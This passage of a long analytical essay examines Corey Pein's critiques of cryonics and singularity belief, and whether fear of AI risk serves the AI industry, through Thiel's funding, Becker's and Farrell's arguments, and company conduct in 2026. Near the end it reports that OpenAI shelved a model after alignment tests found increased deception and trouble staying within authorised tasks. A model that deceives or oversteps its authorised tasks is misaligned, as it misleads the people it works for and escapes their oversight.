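Alcor seems never to have answered Pein. In response to a critical article in MIT Technology Review, it complained that the author had confused cryonics with mind uploading, the copying of a mind into a computer. Alcor said that the most conservative form of its plan is to repair the original brain, which avoids the question of whether a copy is the same person. This reply doesn't address the problem of a missing cooling device. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth, in *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, defended research into brain preservation against the same critic but called Alcor "highly-suspect". Pein's essay gives good reasons not to hire Alcor in 2013, but much weaker reasons to dismiss the possibility of brain preservation, which Hayworth wants scientists to study.

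### The singularity as a religion

The last chapter of Pein's book, "Onward, robot soldiers", moves from cryonics to artificial intelligence. What follows about the book is based on reviews, which convey its tone better than its reasoning. Kirkus Reviews describes conferences "celebrating and promoting the singularity", where seemingly everyone Pein met was sure that the future would be vastly better than the present. He presents Silicon Valley as a lightly disguised confidence game, extending his earlier suspicion of Alcor to a whole industry.

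The comparison with religion recurs in these reviews, but it does not always concern the singularity. In the extract that Climateer Investing reposted, Pein says that people repeated "like scripture" the founding rhetoric that the internet is a level playing field where the best ideas win. The reviews do not make clear whether he discusses Yudkowsky or MIRI.

Pein's earlier Baffler essay, "Cyborg Soothsayers of the High-Tech Hogwash Emporia", was more likely aimed at Singularity University than at MIRI, Yudkowsky's separate organisation. According to Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, Google's founders helped Kurzweil establish the university at a NASA research centre. A similar confusion could arise here because Biopolitical Times recommended an "equally astonishing" article that Pein wrote in 2015, apparently this one, and described it as being about "the Singularity Institute",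 MIRI's old name.

Other writers have worked out the religious comparison more fully. On The Nation's *Tech Won't Save Us* (2024), the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn described Kurzweil's vision, in which all of history moves towards a final transcendence, as "secular eschatology", a doctrine of the end of history without a god. Scholars of religion have also taken up the subject, and Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* introduces a set of papers on it.

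This is fair as a description. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil's promises that people will be funnier, sexier and better at music after the singularity, and that they will "live as long as we want". Together with an end to poverty and disease, these promises resemble the ones made in sermons about heaven. The resemblance is also a reason for caution, because people who badly want something to be true tend to judge the evidence for it too generously, so their confidence should count for less.

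But a forecast's resemblance to a religious story can't show that it is false. Predictions of rising seas resemble the story of Noah, and the seas are rising. Judging a forecast requires examining the mechanism it relies on and checking what has happened so far. Scott Alexander made much the same complaint about a different critic in Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017). A Boston Review essay had sorted futurists by their optimism and by whether they believed in a singularity. Alexander wrote that the essay purported to explain what people should think about the future but never made a real argument.

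### The forecast in 2026

Kurzweil's forecast combines several claims, some of which could prove true even if others prove false. One is that technology will free people from death. The publisher's summary of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* gives 2045 as the date by which people will connect their brains directly to AI and increase their intelligence a millionfold. Nobody has stopped human ageing or revived a cryonics patient. The promise is not yet broken, because the deadline is still nineteen years away, but Pein's scorn for it is as justified now as it was in 2018.

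The claim that AI will speed up its own development is older than Kurzweil's books and does not depend on any claim about immortality. Current Affairs' sceptical essay *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's version. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that the better machine could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

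Part of this is now happening. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from below 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

AI has also done original intellectual work at the highest level. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Pein could not have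 considered these results, since his book appeared two months before OpenAI's first GPT language model, but they are strong evidence against treating the whole forecast as hogwash.

They do not yet establish an intelligence explosion. Good's machine surpasses people at everything, while Claude led about a quarter of one company's research with people supervising. AI's share of the work can also rise quickly while research speeds up only a little, if the tasks it takes over weren't slowing research down. Good's loop leads to an explosion only if machines get better at finding improvements faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Otherwise each round brings a smaller gain than the last and the process levels off, however much of the work the machines do.

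## Whether belief in AI risk serves the industry

A critic who cannot show that a forecast is wrong can still ask who profits from belief in it. Pein did this throughout his book, mostly with beliefs more ordinary than the singularity. Kirkus Reviews quotes his observation that most people in the industry thought their work was moral because it increased consumer choice, and that they saw new technologies as "evidence of progress and therefore innately good". Anyone who believes this need not ask what a particular product does to people.

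In *System shock*, a 2018 radio interview on This Is Hell!, Pein said such beliefs help make the very rich socially acceptable. He said many billionaires owe their money to luck, connections or perhaps unfair competition, but Americans admire the lone genius who starts in a garage, so billionaires "need that mythology".

The same beliefs bring workers into the industry, even though they can ruin those workers. Tribune's *The Self-Serving Myths of Silicon Valley* (2019) retells Pein's story of Adrian, a developer who attempted suicide after his startup failed and left him deep in debt. Pein wrote that people like Adrian were not unusually ambitious and were only doing what they were told, at a time when the Obama White House was promoting a "learn to code" campaign. Tribune's reviewer adds that newcomers without connections or a Stanford degree mostly supplied cheap labour, conference fees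 and an audience.

Pein had also argued in 2014, citing the Koch brothers, that enough money can bring almost any idea to power. Together these remarks amount to a theory of industry ideology, meaning beliefs that make an industry's power and profits look natural or good, whether or not the believers intend it. In this theory, rich patrons decide which ideas spread, and those ideas make the patrons look good.

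Pein does not seem to have applied this theory to AI risk. His targets were optimists who promised paradise. Cleveland Review of Books' *Drones and Dreamers* (2018) quotes him as finding "a tenebrous techie will to power" beneath the industry's talk of saving the world. Someone who expects the industry's main product to kill everyone does not think new technology is innately good. To apply the theory to that person, a critic has to add that fear can also help the industry, because investors will want a share of a machine powerful enough to end the world, and a company that admits the danger can present itself as the right one to build it.

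In 2020, Current Affairs extended the charge of self-serving prophecy to institutes that study existential risk and to OpenAI, which had taken money from Microsoft.

### Why the funding cannot settle the question

The extended argument consists of three claims: people who gain from belief in AI risk pay to promote that belief, the belief helps the industry, and the belief is therefore false. The third claim does not follow from the first two. Companies that sell fire alarms profit from the fear of fire and pay to spread it, but fire is still a real danger.

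Funding does matter to how much weight a reader should give to experts. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. She then hears that twenty researchers consider it likely, and she raises her estimate to 30 percent. Later she learns that a donor chose all twenty because they held this view, and could have found twenty such people whether or not the danger was real. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, tells her what to do:

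odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the danger is real ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

The donor would have found the twenty researchers either way, so the fraction equals one. Their agreement is therefore no evidence, and she should go back to 10 percent, but no lower. If the researchers also gave her an argument, she can check it regardless of who paid for it.

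The same reasoning applies to optimists. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history, and he invests in technology companies. His investments are a reason to give his confidence less weight, but they are not evidence that AI will disappoint.

### Thiel, Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind

Peter Thiel funded both Yudkowsky and Yarvin. The journalist Sam Frank described the connection in *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (Harper's, 2015), a long portrait of the rationalists and the people around them. Yudkowsky met Thiel in 2005 at a dinner held by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, and invited him to speak at the first Singularity Summit. Thiel also put $500,000 into MetaMed, a medical research company that MIRI's former president Michael Vassar started and staffed partly with young rationalists.

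The most valuable result came in 2010, when Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the Summit, which Yudkowsky organised. The magazine Arc reports that Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at a cocktail party in Thiel's townhouse. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor, putting in $2.25 million. Google later bought the company for between $400 million and $650 million.

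Thiel's cheque to DeepMind was about twice MIRI's total revenue for 2012, the first year that the institute took in more than $1 million. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once joked that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can) than anyone else. It suits Altman to say that a critic helped the industry, but the DeepMind story supports him, because Yudkowsky helped one of the leading AI companies find funding while trying to prevent dangerous AI.

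Funding MIRI would have been a poor way for Thiel to protect his investments, though. The founders, investor and host were all at the party because they took superhuman AI seriously, and Thiel could invest in that expectation. But he had no obvious way to make money from the further belief that such an AI would probably kill its makers. He also does not appear to want policies based on that belief, since the New Statesman (2025) quotes him as saying that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist".

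The history also fits badly with Pein's idea that patrons decide what spreads, because writing about AI risk also won readers, and sometimes money, by persuading people. Frank attributed MIRI's support to Yudkowsky's rhetorical ability as much as to any technical skill. His best evidence was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry, which Yudkowsky had been publishing for free since 2010. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong readers, a quarter of the 1,636 respondents had found the site through it. Elon Musk, later a crucial early backer of OpenAI, tweeted his worry about digital superintelligence in August 2014 after reading *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

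Later donors had a larger effect. In an interview with Ketcham in *Adam Becker; The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, the science writer Adam Becker said that billionaires had funded these ideas and that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had given hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of the money came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. Donations that large shape a field by determining which questions young researchers can be paid to study.

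Moskovitz got rich from technology, but that doesn't show that he gains from belief in AI risk. A critic would have to explain how people's fear of AI makes him richer or more powerful. That is easier to do for a company that sells AI than for a donor who funds people trying to restrain it.

### Becker's stronger version

Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) makes the case better than Pein's theory can, because it includes the pessimists from the start. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review for the national security site Lawfare, describes the book's main idea, the "ideology of technological salvation". On this view, people need only align the AI (make its goals match human ones) and avert the apocalypse, and technology will do the rest. Hope and fear are both part of this belief, as they are for Yudkowsky, who fears extinction but also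 looks forward to perfect health, immortality and something better than "mansions with robotic servants for everyone", provided that people get AI right. Becker can therefore group him with Kurzweil even though they disagree about the odds.

Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, says the combination of ambition and alarm lets OpenAI and its rival Anthropic claim to be shaping a better future and warding off a worse one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns of havoc if nobody controls AI, but also hopes for a "country of geniuses in a data center" that would cure most cancers and double the human lifespan. A customer or government minister who accepts both views has a reason to want Anthropic ahead of its competitors.

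The companies also control much of the evidence, with a near monopoly on data about what the most advanced systems can do. Farrell cites work by Ilan Strauss and colleagues that found that Google DeepMind's papers were cited more than those of the four most influential universities combined. This part of the argument does not depend on anyone's motives, because even honest researchers at a laboratory would choose which results outsiders see and which problems seem urgent.

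Farrell also reports, from private conversations, that Biden administration officials expected AI to be able to improve itself fairly soon, and that this was their main reason for denying China the most advanced chips. Amodei later co-wrote articles about the danger of Chinese AI, and Altman warned that America was "barely ahead". The policy favoured American AI companies over Chinese ones, but American chipmakers lost customers, so it did not benefit the whole industry.

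Farrell thinks the great majority of believers are not unusually hypocritical, although a founder may struggle to understand criticism if understanding it would jeopardize the next funding round. He compares them with the Calvinists in Max Weber's account of capitalism, who accumulated capital because their fear of damnation drove them to work and save. Fear of AI may likewise have produced companies that nobody would otherwise have funded.

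OpenAI is the best example. Farrell says its founders persuaded rich people that someone had to deal with the coming singularity, and made it a nonprofit because they did not trust commercial interests to get AI right. They then found that better models required enormous amounts of computing, and therefore commercial backers. When sceptical board members dismissed Altman for a reported lack of candour, he returned with Microsoft's support and they lost their seats. So belief in AI risk helped to start the company, but had much less influence on how it was run once large sums were involved.

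This is strong evidence that the belief has helped the industry, but Farrell's chronology weakens the suspicion that anyone invented it for that purpose. He traces the main ideas to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge in the 1990s and to Kurzweil and Yudkowsky in the 2000s, long before companies were selling chatbots. He sees this as a fault, because people are judging real systems by old thought experiments. It could equally count in the ideas' favour, because people who gave the warning before the product existed were not advertising it.

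Becker seems to have understood that a list of donors would not refute the forecast. He told Ketcham that critics had not yet offered a detailed scientific rebuttal. Farrell also gives a separate reason for doubt, which is that he and most members of the main American association of AI researchers did not expect current methods to produce self-improving AGI soon. That is the right kind of argument, but he made it in June 2025. Because AI now leads a growing part of AI research, the argument needs to be made again with current evidence.

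### The rationalists' replies

No rationalist seems to have answered Pein on this point, but some have answered critics who made similar charges. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan replied to Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, who coined the acronym TESCREAL. Brennan's main example is the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Andreessen, both of whom Torres and Gebru place in the TESCREAL bundle. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who push for delay are to blame for the deaths of the sick and hungry whom AI could have saved.

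Brennan grants that the two men share assumptions. Both think that human minds are not special, the future will soon become very strange, AI is among the most important technologies, and intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. In the same way, Republicans and Democrats would look similar to a medieval peasant because both want citizens to elect their leaders. Brennan argues that it is a mistake to confuse the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone taking part. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and many people who build AI have never heard of these ideologies.

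Farrell's statement that rationalists and longtermists founded OpenAI is open to the same objection. It is truer of some of the people around the company than of Altman or Musk, who came to worry about AI without really belonging to either group.

Brennan also argues that the real dispute is factual. Whatever their philosophy, people who think AI might cause extinction within thirty years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change. Torres, the best-known critic of the bundle, even supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to Yudkowsky's position on policy.

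This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that Yudkowsky and Andreessen want the same thing. It is a weaker answer to Becker, who can reply that the premise they share is what makes the companies money. If everyone in the argument agrees that AI is the most important technology of the century, AI companies benefit whichever side wins the debate, unless the side that wants a halt wins and gets one.

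Frank had made a different charge in Harper's, that Thiel, Vassar and Yudkowsky take it on faith that corporate capitalism, left unchecked a little longer, will bring widespread abundance. At a rationalist workshop, he found that almost everyone considered politics tribal and upsetting, and that talk soon returned to philosophy and mathematics. People who avoid politics in this way can serve an industry without praising it, because they don't challenge its power.

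LessWrong readers had mixed reactions to Frank's article, though not to anything by Pein. Several resented his attention to people's twitches and ill-fitting clothes, which they thought made the ideas look mad without refuting them. Others found the portrait affectionate. One wanted to publicise surveys in which liberals outnumbered libertarians on the site, a fair answer to the subtitle's phrase "apocalyptic libertarians". Frank joined the discussion and said that he had not written the headlines and did not consider the group typical of Silicon Valley. Most of the discussion concerned tone and publicity, so Frank's point about capitalism went largely unanswered.

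### The companies' conduct since 2025

Yudkowsky has since given a better answer in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where he and Soares urge governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wants an international ban on the industry's most ambitious project, so Frank's description of him as trusting unchecked capitalism no longer fits. The ban would also destroy much of the value investors see in OpenAI and Anthropic.

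A company can still accept the premise that superintelligence is near and dangerous, but ignore the conclusion and offer to build it carefully. The warnings may have quite different effects from those intended, as happened with the introduction to DeepMind.

A better test is whether the companies ever act on the worry when it costs them money. OpenAI did so in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (Reuters, September 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. If talk of danger were only marketing, OpenAI would have had little reason to hold back a nearly finished product.

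This evidence has limits, because customers don't want a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions either, and an ordinary software company might delay a release over less. Companies that warn of catastrophe are also still building models and raising money. OpenAI didn't wait long to release the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) records in "AI #195" as coming out that month. Anthropic, founded by people who left OpenAI because they wanted to take AI risk more seriously, filed to go public in October, as Fortune (October 2026) reported in "Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...".

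They also want to help set their own limits. On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (The Next Web, November 2026).

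Becker's readers will recognise the pattern of a company describing a danger, presenting itself as responsible and then proposing the measure by which others should judge it. Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan works for a competitor, but anyone can check his objection. If he is right, a laboratory could stay within the limit while its systems became much more dangerous.

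Still, the proposal is an odd way to protect a market leader, because a ceiling on capability would restrict the most advanced laboratories first and give slower rivals time to catch up. It would favour OpenAI mainly if proving that safeguards were adequate cost so much that only the largest companies could afford it, or if the companies decided what counted as adequate. OpenAI's willingness to accept a limit that outsiders could measure and enforce would be harder to explain as self-interest, and better evidence of sincerity than the proposal is.
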